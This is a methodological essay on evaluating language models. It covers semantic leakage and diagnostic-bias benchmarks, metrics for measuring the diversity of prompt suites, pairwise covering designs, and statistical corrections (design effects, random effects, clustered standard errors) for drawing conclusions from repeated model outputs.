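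But the clinicians saw only 21 of the 100 cases, and the models' results on those 21 were unusually dramatic. This table shows how often models chose the tempting diagnosis. The three frontier models are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also one of the 20 main models.

| Models | Cases | Instruction | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 main models | The clinicians' 21 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 88.7% |
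| 20 main models | All 100 | Ordinary | 23.1% | 57.9% |
| 20 main models | All 100 | Consider base rates | 16.7% | 35.1% |
| 3 frontier models | The clinicians' 21 | Ordinary | 0.1% | 59.4% |
| 3 frontier models | All 100 | Ordinary | 22.6% | 50.7% |
| 3 frontier models | All 100 | Consider base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% |

For the 20 main models, the detail raised the rate of the tempting diagnosis by 87 percentage points in the clinicians' cases and by 35 points in the full set. Since every case had the same number of answers, we can work out by subtraction that the rate in the other 79 cases rose by only 21 points, from about 29% to about 50%. The effect is real in both groups, but it is about four times as large in the clinicians' cases, so someone who read only the comparison with clinicians would overestimate it for the rest of the suite.

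The other 79 cases may also be less clear. For these cases, even without the striking detail, the main models gave the intended diagnosis only about 54% of the time, compared with 90% for the clinicians' cases. Either these cases are harder or some of the intended answers are debatable, and no outside clinicians have checked them.

The instruction to consider base rates asked the models to prioritize common causes and the whole case, and not to treat a vivid detail as decisive unless it materially changed the probability. With the vivid detail present, this instruction raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 46.2% to 75.0%, about the same as its 74.8% without the detail. An instruction to watch for rare and serious diseases had the opposite effect. It led the main models to choose the tempting diagnosis in 75.1% of cases when the detail was present, and in 48.1% even when it was absent. A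 model's measured susceptibility therefore depends heavily on a few sentences of instructions, which a hospital could write either way.

In RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a researcher named Dietrich says that authoritative wording misled models badly, while details that are "salient but irrelevant" may be easier for them to discount. The comparison is between kinds of misleading prompt, so it doesn't contradict the malaria result, but it suggests that an odd detail may not be the greatest danger in every branch of medicine.

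### When the detail should change the answer

A model could pass every test described so far by ignoring details altogether. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this opposite fault with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, the control case describes a patient with one disease. The second case, called the trap, keeps most of the description but replaces the key evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the correct diagnosis.

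The main score, the Bias Trap Rate, is the percentage of pairs with a correctly diagnosed control in which the model repeated that diagnosis for the trap. The rate was 51.9% for GPT-5, 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 controls correctly. In 28 of these pairs it repeated the diagnosis even though the evidence had changed, in 16 it switched to the right one, and in 10 it switched to some other disease.

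Accuracy on the controls is low partly by design. The researchers kept only cases in which the two competing diseases had probabilities within half a percentage point of each other in the original data. This makes the controls hard to get right, and a model that does so may have been lucky. The traps should be easier if the new evidence is decisive, which makes the failures on them more striking.

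Four physicians checked whether the new evidence was decisive in 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. The suite also includes only pairs for which at least two of three model judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the trap pointed to the new disease. So models that could often recognise the right diagnosis when somebody proposed it failed to reach it on their own. This seems to be because they didn't use the evidence rather than because they lacked medical knowledge.

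Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that better models develop stronger expectations, which make them more likely to miss contrary evidence, but their results support this only weakly. They found no meaningful correlation between model size and the Bias Trap Rate. Lingshu-7B had the lowest rate of the unassisted models, but it diagnosed only 14.9% of the controls correctly, so its rate is hard to interpret.

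The two medical suites would be more useful together. A model should discount every striking detail in the malaria study, so any instruction that makes models pay less attention to details will look like an improvement. Running the base-rate instruction on the traps would show whether it also makes a model such as Claude Opus 4.8 overlook decisive symptoms. A hospital would want to know that before adopting the instruction, even if it stopped the model from diagnosing malaria after every trip to Nigeria.

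### What a short test can still do

Defenders of short tests can reply that short prompts make it easier to trace a change in the output to its cause, and that realism was never the goal. Lum and colleagues themselves say that standard benchmarks remain useful. Selvam and colleagues point out that Winogender was meant to reveal the presence of bias, not to prove its absence. Other researchers later used it to rank models.

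This defence works when the claim is that an influence exists. If a model reliably answers "eucalyptus" to even one prompt, an irrelevant mention of an animal can affect what the model says a person eats, even if the effect disappears when the prompt is reworded. The same evidence can't show that one model leaks less than another, because the order of models changed most easily in the studies of rewording and realistic tasks. It is even weaker evidence that a model is safe, since a model that completes the short koala prompt with "pizza" may still put eucalyptus in a story.

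A short test can also help find a cause inside the model, as long as somebody then checks it in a realistic setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows why this check matters in hiring. Simple instructions not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias in plain tests. But when the researchers added company names, descriptions of company culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the bias came back, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

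The researchers then used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in the model's internal numbers that represent race and gender, and neutralised them. This also reduced the bias in the realistic hiring prompts, usually to under 1% and always to below 2.5%, so the model had been using those directions when it read realistic job applications too. A leakage study that used short prompts to weaken the link between koalas and eucalyptus could check whether the change carries over to a realistic task by asking the model to plan a week of dinners for someone whose profile mentions a love of koalas.

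## What makes a prompt suite diverse?

A prompt suite is diverse when its prompts differ in ways that could change the result. A large suite isn't necessarily diverse. Smilga's 660 colour prompts, for example, use only 20 sentence frames, and another colour term would add 20 prompts but no new frame.

*Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as diverse, and found that the makers of only 52.9% explained why diverse data was necessary. People often confuse size with diversity. The makers of one collection of crowd photographs, for example, argued that its large number of images "results in increased diversity". Makers also measured the same kind of diversity differently. Of two datasets that were said to have diverse weather, one had nine weather categories and the other had three.

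Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers treat diversity like any other measurement by stating which differences they mean, choosing something observable to represent each one, and checking that the resulting measure is reliable and valid. But *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that it is often still unclear which definition of diversity a paper uses.

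For a leakage suite, a difference between prompts matters if there is good reason to think that leakage depends on it.

### The dimensions that matter

The category of the concept is the most obvious dimension, because a suite that tests only animals can't show whether colours leak. Chen and colleagues divide their 246 concept prompts into 21 category groups, or about 12 prompts per group. Categories should include phrases and abstract ideas as well as animals and colours. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan found that the correlation between abstractness and male associations averaged 0.25 for phrases but only 0.09 for single words, so a suite of single words would have missed most of the effect.

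The type of association also matters. Across Smilga's four models, the average BERTScore Leak-Rate was 74.3% when the answer was something other than a colour and 67.4% when it was a colour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 30 points. Smilga had expected more leakage when both the concept and the answer were colours, because a model could repeat the colour from the prompt. Köprü and colleagues study mood associations, another type that a suite about koalas and colours would not detect.

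Templates matter because some sentences leave many more reasonable endings open than others. The prompt's writing style may matter too. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 imaginary people. These came from 100 short character descriptions, each in 12 versions that added an age range, a native language, a level of education, or a gender or sexual identity. The study removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer, but the tested models' scores still changed with the style, and most styles lowered them. The questions tested reading, common sense and programming, so the results don't show that style affects leakage, but nearly all leakage prompts are written in the same plain, correct English.

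The style and length of the output belong on the list because the same model can leak in stories and not in short jokes.

Adding languages to a prompt suite doesn't always add much variety. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and described the coverage as "wide but thin", with most of the depth in a small core of languages. A leakage suite in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian would cover three languages, but they are closely related and share many idioms.

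The concept's position in the prompt could affect comparisons between models. In Smilga's templates the concept came first, and she suggests that the words at the end of the prompt influenced her two smallest models more. If small models rely mostly on recent words, they might leak more when the concept comes last, and part of the apparent effect of model size would be due to position.

The last dimension is whether the concept concerns the person the model is asked about, somebody else, or nobody in particular. Chen and colleagues found that this made little difference to semantic leakage in nine models. If newer models behave the same way, a suite's author could use fewer prompts for this dimension and more for the others.

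### Where the prompts come from

Every way of collecting prompts leaves something out. Zhao and colleagues found that, for about three-quarters of the datasets they studied, the creators seldom discussed the limits of their collection method.

Writing prompts by hand gives the most control over whether a concept is really irrelevant, but it limits the suite to associations the writer can think of. Slot-filling makes it easy to add concepts but doesn't add situations. Natural text, such as the Wikipedia sentences in BOLD, has more varied wording, but its coverage is uneven and it rarely comes in matched pairs. Zhao and colleagues warn that data from the web may capture mainly "canonical" perspectives.

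Sampling from a word list can supply concepts that a prompt author wouldn't think of. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) drew starting words for a test of creative association from a dictionary project that sorts universal concepts into 22 domains, such as time, quantity and motion. They took five words from each domain, one from each of five equal intervals of frequency in American English, for a total of 110. This method prevents common words and favourite subjects from dominating. But it leaves out personal names and idioms, and it doesn't show what each word is associated with. A rare word may have no association clear enough to recognise in an answer.

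Word-association norms supply that missing information. Psychologists collect them by giving people a cue word and asking what comes to mind. The largest English collection, SWOW-EN, has 12,282 cues. For each cue, 100 people gave three responses each, which produced more than 150,000 different cue-response pairs. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand" first. Researchers can use these percentages to choose strong, moderate and weak associations.

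Researchers have also asked models for associations. To build one collection, LWOW, they gave the SWOW-EN cues to three models 100 times each, and they found that the human responses were considerably more diverse. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* repeated the procedure with 490 cues and different settings. At temperature 1, people gave 30 different first responses to "beach", Mistral gave 17, Llama gave four, and Qwen answered "sand" every time. Norms from Qwen alone would therefore be a poor source of weaker associations. Human norms, however, can't include associations that only a model has. Both kinds of norms supply only words, so somebody still has to write a sentence in which the association is irrelevant.

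A language model can also write the sentences, but they may be very similar to each other. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared maths problems written by people and by six models. About 49% of the human problems asked students to compute something, versus 81% of the models' problems. In feedback on essays, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more alike than the human ones. The gap grew to between 48% and 59% after the researchers masked superficial differences, so more of the variety was superficial in the models' comments than in the human ones.

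*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that most models wrote test questions about as varied as those written by people, although GPT-4.1's were less varied despite being clear and correct. Careful selection may help make prompts more varied. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) filters different wordings of a question for variety and then checks that the meaning hasn't changed. For a leakage suite, people would also need to check that the concept is still irrelevant.

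### Counting categories and measuring distance

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) distinguishes three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A suite with 100 prompts about animals and one about colours has two categories but poor balance. A suite about koalas, pandas and sloths may have good balance but little disparity.

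Counting the prompts in each category shows both variety and balance. Entropy combines the two into one number. If category *i* contains a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the prompts, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The exponential of the entropy, *e<sup>H</sup>*, is easier to interpret because it is an effective number of categories. Three equal categories give 3. Smilga counts 330, 330 and 60 prompts in her three groups, which gives about 2.5.

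Neither measure accounts for disparity, since both treat koalas and pandas as no more alike than koalas and violins. Average embedding distance is the usual alternative. For *n* prompts with embeddings **x**<sub>1</sub> to **x**<sub>n</sub>, it is

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j)\big)$$

The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. *The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows the idea of an effective number from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species. The first step is to make a table *K* that lists the similarity of every prompt to every other, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself. The next is to divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues, which here are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the similarity is spread over independent directions. If these are *λ*<sub>1</sub> to *λ*<sub>n</sub>, the score is

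$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum.

We can check this on four prompts that form two identical pairs. Suppose the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2, the number of different prompts.

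Average distance gives a less useful answer. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.67. Four different prompts with a similarity of ⅓ between any two would have the same average, because every distance would be 0.67, even though none of them is a copy. The Vendi score distinguishes the two sets. The second set's eigenvalues are ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙, which raises the score to about 3.5.

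Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures by building collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one component of diversity. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. They advise against average distance, although it is the most common choice. Graph Entropy did best on sentences from Wikipedia. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to just one component, so a higher score doesn't show which kind of diversity has increased.

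The results also depended on the embedding model. Average distance did better with one alternative model, and none of the measures were suitable for measuring diversity of meaning when used with a model designed to capture writing style. Nobody knows whether the measures would rank the same way for a suite of about 100 prompts.

The team's own tool, described in *emb-diversity* (2026), passed an easier test. Its Vendi score and average distance both rose as the researchers added new kinds of text to a news sample, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. But they added the more internally varied kinds last, so the rise came partly from variety within each kind.

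### Better scores without more variety

An author can raise any of these scores without adding anything useful. Dividing categories more finely increases their number, so Smilga's 11 colours become 33 categories if every shade counts separately. Copying her 60 prompts about names and expressions until there were 330 would raise the effective number of categories from 2.5 to 3.

Rewording prompts can raise the average distance between them without testing anything new. *DevBench* (2026), a suite of programming tasks, compares its items by their words and reports an average similarity of only 0.094. A measure like that would rate "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and "Her brother adores pandas. The dish she orders most is" as very different, because the only word they share is "is". But both prompts test whether a model gives a person the diet of an animal mentioned in the prompt. Adding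 a few sentences from a tax form would also raise the average distance, even though they wouldn't test for any unintended association.

The Vendi score has a similar weakness because embeddings can reflect wording as well as meaning. *The Vendi Score* describes it as a kind of effective rank, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the effective rank of a set of model responses could rise just because vocabulary and sentence structure vary more. In that paper, a separate estimate of the number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4 with two reworded instructions, so the added variety wasn't entirely superficial. An author of a leakage suite could make a similar check by computing the score on the concept and the expected answer, such as "koalas, eucalyptus", instead of the whole sentence.

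Selecting prompts by a diversity score makes that score weaker evidence that the suite is diverse. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a model writes five versions of each test item, and a program keeps the one whose word-frequency entropy differs most from that of earlier items. This may well prevent near-copies, but checking whether the finished test is diverse then requires a different measure.

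Zhao and colleagues suggest two general checks. Measures of the same kind of diversity should agree with one another, and a measure of diversity should not correlate with something unrelated. For example, if a suite's Vendi score changes a lot when its author lengthens the prompts without adding concepts or situations, the score is partly measuring length.

### Sixteen prompts instead of 1,024

A suite should cover combinations of dimensions as well as each dimension separately, because dimensions can interact. A suite could include stories and Hebrew prompts but no stories in Hebrew. Testing every combination soon requires many prompts, since five dimensions with four levels each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

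Software testers deal with this by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. *TestifAI* (2026) calls such a set of tests a covering array. For five dimensions with four levels each, 16 prompts are enough, as in this design. The rows give the category of the concept, the columns give whom it concerns, and each cell gives the output, the concept's position in the prompt and the language.

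| Concept | The person asked about | A relative | A stranger | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | phrase, start, English | joke, middle, Chinese | email, end, Hebrew | story, system prompt, Spanish |
| Colour | joke, end, Spanish | phrase, system prompt, Hebrew | story, start, Chinese | email, middle, English |
| Food | email, system prompt, Chinese | story, end, English | phrase, middle, Spanish | joke, start, Hebrew |
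| Job | story, middle, Hebrew | email, start, Spanish | joke, system prompt, English | phrase, end, Chinese |

Any two levels from different dimensions appear together in exactly one cell. For example, the cell for a colour and a stranger could be a Chinese prompt that begins by mentioning a stranger's yellow coat and then asks for a story about somebody else. No smaller design could cover every pair, because two dimensions with four levels each already have 16 pairs.

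*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a set. This design covers all pairs but only 25% of combinations of three levels (160 out of 640). It has an English story, a story with an animal in the prompt, and an English prompt with an animal. It has no English story with an animal in the prompt, so it would miss a leak that occurs only when all three are present.

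The word "valid" matters for leakage. If one of the outputs were a recipe, the food row would need a combination in which somebody likes mangoes and the model has to suggest a dish. The mangoes might then be relevant, and mentioning them wouldn't be a leak.

Another weakness is that with one prompt per cell, we can't tell whether a result comes from the combination or from the particular words. Using seven concepts per cell would give 112 prompts, about as many as in the original leakage suite. Each level would appear in 28 of them, enough for a rough comparison. Even then, if stories seemed to leak more than emails, the cause might be an interaction between two other dimensions, because the design includes only a quarter of the three-way combinations, too few to separate these explanations.

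*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models on 1,500 questions about images, using 20 ways of degrading the image (five types at four strengths) and 20 ways of altering the question. It ran all 400 combinations, so it could show how much any smaller selection would have missed.

Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly after each change on its own, they answered 26% to 29% incorrectly under at least one combination of changes. Designs with 25 combinations, which covered every pair of levels, found only 53% to 57% of these affected questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%.

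These failures occurred in fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on those questions, so any small design would probably miss many of them. Leakage is much more common, and 16 prompts would probably be enough to show that a model leaks. But the comparison with the strongest changes shows that balanced coverage is not the fastest way to find failures. An author needs balanced coverage to learn which kinds of prompt leak, but strong associations are better for finding striking leaks.

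### Auditing the 109 prompts

Gonen and colleagues call their suite "diverse" in their abstract, but they don't measure its diversity or say how many prompts each category has. They print 23 of their short English prompts as examples, not counting a pair about hospital jobs that illustrates gender bias. This table compares the suite with the list of dimensions.

| Dimension | What the suite has | What is missing |
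|---|---|---|
| Concept category | Colours, food, animals, songs, occupations, names, idioms and others | Counts per category |
| Type of association | Diets, typical objects, cultural pairings, literal meanings of idioms | Deliberately weak associations |
| Template | 12 sentence frames in the 23 printed prompts | A count for the whole suite |
| Output | Short completions | Longer texts, except in separate experiments |
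| Language | English, with Chinese, Hebrew and mixed versions | Prompts that began in another language, apart from replacements for idioms and names |
| Position | The first sentence in all 23 printed prompts | Concepts in the middle or at the end |
| Whom it concerns | The same person in about half of the printed prompts, usually a friend or relative in the others | Strangers |

The suite is most diverse in its concepts and templates. The 12 frames in the examples have an effective number of about 11, and each appears about twice on average, compared with 33 times in Smilga's template prompts. But authors choose examples to interest readers, so the other 86 prompts may be more repetitive. The full list is online, so anyone could check this in an afternoon by counting its frames and categories.

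The clearest gap is in the name's position within the prompt. The separate experiments vary it slightly, since the request for a story about Coral puts the name at the end, but they also change the length and style of the output. If those stories leaked more or less than the short completions, it would be unclear whether position was the reason.

The suite also leaves many combinations of its dimensions untested. Across their separate experiments, Gonen and colleagues used five language settings (English, Chinese, Hebrew and two mixtures) and three kinds of output (short completions, stories and recipes). They tested seven of the 15 possible pairs, with short completions in all five settings but stories and recipes only in English. Pairwise coverage of language and output is 47%.

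Chen and colleagues' suite has more than twice as many concept prompts and varies much more carefully who the concept is about, but it covers only English and short answers. Counting its three versions separately would give 738 prompts but overstate the number of different concepts.

Some of the gaps in the original suite would be easy to fill. Its Hebrew version already includes names such as Lake, so asking for Hebrew stories about children with those names would cover one of the eight missing pairs.

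## What can be concluded about prompts that were not tested?

How far a result extends beyond the tested prompts depends on the claim and on how the researchers chose the prompts. Gonen and colleagues chose 109 prompts that seemed likely to leak, so their results support some claims much better than others.

The target population is the full range of prompts that a conclusion is about. It might be every request people send to a chatbot in a month, or something much narrower, such as every sentence of the form "He likes ___. His favorite food is" with an animal in the gap. A narrow population is far easier to sample, but conclusions about it are less interesting.

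### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the 109 prompts provide |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail can influence the model | One pair of prompts whose outputs keep differing when rerun | More than enough |
| Model A leaks more than model B | Outputs from both models for the same prompts | An answer for this suite |
| Leakage occurs in a certain share of use | A random sample of that use | No estimate |
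| Leakage is absent or extremely rare | A very large random sample and a score that would detect a leak | No evidence |

One pair can be enough to show that an association exists. Suppose a model answers "eucalyptus" in all ten outputs for the koala prompt and in none of the ten for its control. If mentioning koalas made no difference, the chance that all ten of those answers would come from the koala prompt is 1 in 184,756. The researcher should still rerun the pair, because anyone who tries enough pairs will find some that differ by luck. In *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the cautious rule that a finding holds only in situations very similar to the original. He thinks even this can be too generous, because some findings don't hold up in the original situation either.

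Estimating the share of real requests that lead to a leak requires a different kind of study. Researchers could draw requests at random from a chatbot's logs and mark any detail irrelevant to the task. They would then delete that detail to make a control prompt and ask readers to judge the two outputs without knowing which prompt produced which. If 5% of requests led to a leak, a sample of about 1,800 would give a margin of error of one percentage point.

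Hand-picked prompts can give a higher figure than random ones, as the hand-picked secret words did in Holtzman and West's test. But even their 15 random nouns were not a sample of what people ask chatbots to do.

### Repeated outputs are not new prompts

Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt up to ten times at each of four temperatures, producing up to 4,360 outputs per model. Treating these outputs as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake, similar to one the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised in 1973.

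Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain Clark's argument with an example he took from Coleman. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random, and the nouns happen to be easy to type. Another picks a different set, and the verbs happen to be easy. If both test enough people, one will have statistically significant evidence that nouns are typed faster, and the other will have equally strong evidence for verbs. Testing more people gives a more precise answer about the chosen words but doesn't show whether other words would behave the same way.

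Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters commit it when they analyse their words as if no others mattered, then draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended, so a test meant to produce them 5% of the time could do so half the time.

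In a leakage study, the prompts correspond to Clark's words and the repeated outputs to his participants. Ball and colleagues found the same problem when they asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count words in lists. It correctly counted "mango" in 48.2% of 500 random lists of 20 mangoes and peaches, with a usual margin of error of 4.4 points, but its accuracy was only 29.6% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra". That margin covered only the random order of the list, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound.

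Schuurman (2011), in a set of seminar slides, summarises a reply to Clark that carefully matching the items greatly reduces the bias. For example, if the nouns and verbs are equally long and common, neither set is likely to be much easier. Leakage suites are very closely matched, since each test prompt has its own control. This prevents an easy sentence from looking like a leak, but the concept "koala" may still leak much more than "violin". Matching can't remove that variation, so a different set of concepts could give a different Leak-Rate.

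### What 4,360 outputs are worth

The loss of information depends on how similar the scores from one prompt are. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of two outputs from the same prompt. It is 1 if a prompt either always leaks or never does, and 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference. With *m* outputs per prompt, and a variance of σ² for a single score, the variance of the prompt's total score is

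$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which repeated outputs increase the variance compared with the same number of independent ones. For 40 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. The 4,360 outputs therefore give an estimate about as precise as 4,360/20.5, or about 213, independent outputs would.

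The standard error is the typical size of sampling error. For a rate of 75%, ignoring ties, it is √(0.75 × 0.25/4,360), or 0.7 percentage points, if all the outputs are independent. With 213 independent outputs, it is 3.0 points. This table shows that more repetition would help very little.

| Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
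| 1 | 109 | 109 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1,090 | 198 | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 4,360 | 213 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 109,000 | 218 | 2.9 points |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since Gonen and colleagues don't report the actual value. If it were 0.1, the outputs would be equivalent to about 890 independent ones, and if it were 0.9, to only about 121. Anyone with the original outputs could calculate the correlation.

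*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives similar advice about repeating questions. Repetition helps until the randomness between runs is small compared with the differences between questions, and after that only new questions help. Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the problem. In Miller's true-or-false example, a temperature of 0 removes the randomness between runs but triples the variation between questions, so the total error is the same as with one ordinary output per question.

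### A p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰

Gonen and colleagues obtained their *p*-values from a t-test on "the lists of the Leak-Rate values". They don't say whether each value on a list comes from one output or is the average for one prompt.

The significance test almost certainly treated each output, rather than each prompt's average, as one data point. With a Leak-Rate of 75%, 109 prompt averages could give a *p*-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only if their standard deviation were about 3 points. But even if all 109 prompts were equally likely to leak, averages of 40 outputs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance.

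If the standard error is really 3.0 points, a Leak-Rate of 75% is still more than eight standard errors above 50%. The *p*-value would be around 10⁻¹³, so sampling luck is still very unlikely to explain the result. The correction matters more for weaker results. GPT-4's 61.2% by SentenceBERT would be a little over three standard errors above 50%, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

Neither version of the *p*-value accounts for how the authors chose the prompts. At best, either version supports a conclusion about other prompts that the same authors would have thought likely to leak.

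### Random effects and clustered errors

Statisticians handle this problem by treating prompts as random effects. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains that a random effect is usually a factor whose values researchers regard as a sample from a larger population. For instance, someone who studies a few logical arguments normally wants to draw conclusions about all arguments of that type.

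Smilga's colour prompts need two main random effects, because she put the same 33 colour terms into each of 20 templates. We can write the score for template *t*, colour *c* and run *r* as

$$y_{tcr}=\mu+a_t+b_c+g_{tc}+e_{tcr}$$

Here *μ* is the average Leak-Rate, *a* is how far the template departs from it, *b* is how far the colour does, *g* is an effect of that particular combination, and *e* is the randomness of a single run. With *T* templates, *C* colours and *R* runs, the variance of the overall average is

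$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{TC}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{TCR}$$

Running each prompt more times reduces only the last term. Suppose templates and colours each account for 10% of the variance in Smilga's scores. At a Leak-Rate of 75% with one run per prompt, the standard error would be 4.2 points, but treating the 660 prompts as independent would give 1.7. Doubling the number of templates would reduce the standard error more than doubling the number of colour terms would.

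Clustered standard errors are a simpler alternative. Miller starts with the ordinary standard error and corrects it for scores within a group that tend to be high or low together:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here *s* with subscripts *i* and *c* is the score of item *i* in group *c*, *s̄* is the average score, and *n* is the total number of scores. Two scores in the same group give a positive product if both are above average or both are below it, so the error grows when the group's scores agree. The corrected error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the ordinary one on a test that asked 250 maths questions in ten languages. The leakage suite's Chinese and Hebrew versions raise the same issue, because translating "koalas"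 into each language doesn't add a new concept.

Clustered standard errors require a reasonable number of groups. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that they are unreliable for small suites. They recommend Bayesian models, which can include the groups directly, but these models involve more assumptions, which can affect the result. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which used paired prompts, a Bayesian model gave a narrower interval than clustered errors did, partly because of its assumptions and partly because of an approximation.

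The same study shows how easily Clark's problem recurs. A stricter check left only seven items, too few for the planned test, so the researchers instead tested 98 comparisons based on those items and got *p* = 0.001. If each item counted as one observation, the smallest possible *p*-value in a two-sided test of that type would be 2/2⁷, or about 0.016.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines error from wording, temperature and the choice of model judge, as well as from the choice of prompts. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. In leakage studies, the choice of similarity method is also a source of error. GPT-4's Leak-Rate differs by 23 points between SentenceBERT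 and OpenAI's embeddings, far more than the sampling error of 3 points.

Messing also compared ways to use a fixed budget on a multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings.

### Does GPT-4o really leak more than GPT-4?

The results are much weaker evidence about similar prompts than about the 109 that were tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's online summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized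 accuracy.

By BERTScore, GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was 76.9% and GPT-4's was 70.8%. If we again assume a correlation of 0.5 within prompts, the margin of error for these exact prompts is about 1.3 points, because only the randomness between runs matters. The difference of 6.1 points is well above that, so GPT-4o clearly leaks more on this suite.

For the wider population of prompts, we also have to allow for the choice of prompts. Both models completed the same ones, so comparing the models prompt by prompt removes some of the uncertainty if the prompts that leak in one tend to leak in the other. With no correlation between the two models' scores, the margin would be about 8.3 points, larger than the difference itself. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 5.9 points, and the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 12 points.

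Miller and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommend this paired comparison. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired comparisons and clustered errors, and notes that all its methods are decades old.

Comparing many models also risks false positives. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so we would expect about four to look significant at the 5% level even if the models did not differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how to include all the models in one analysis, although a standard correction for multiple comparisons is only approximate there. The analysis should also include an effect for each question, because an effect for each group of questions does little to improve comparisons between models. For Smilga's suite, that means an effect for each prompt as well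 as each template.

### When no prompt leaks

Suppose a researcher draws 109 prompts at random, collects one output from each, and finds no leaks. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/109), which is zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this falsely suggests certainty and recommend other intervals for small samples.

We can work out a sensible limit by hand. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no leaks in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

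$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

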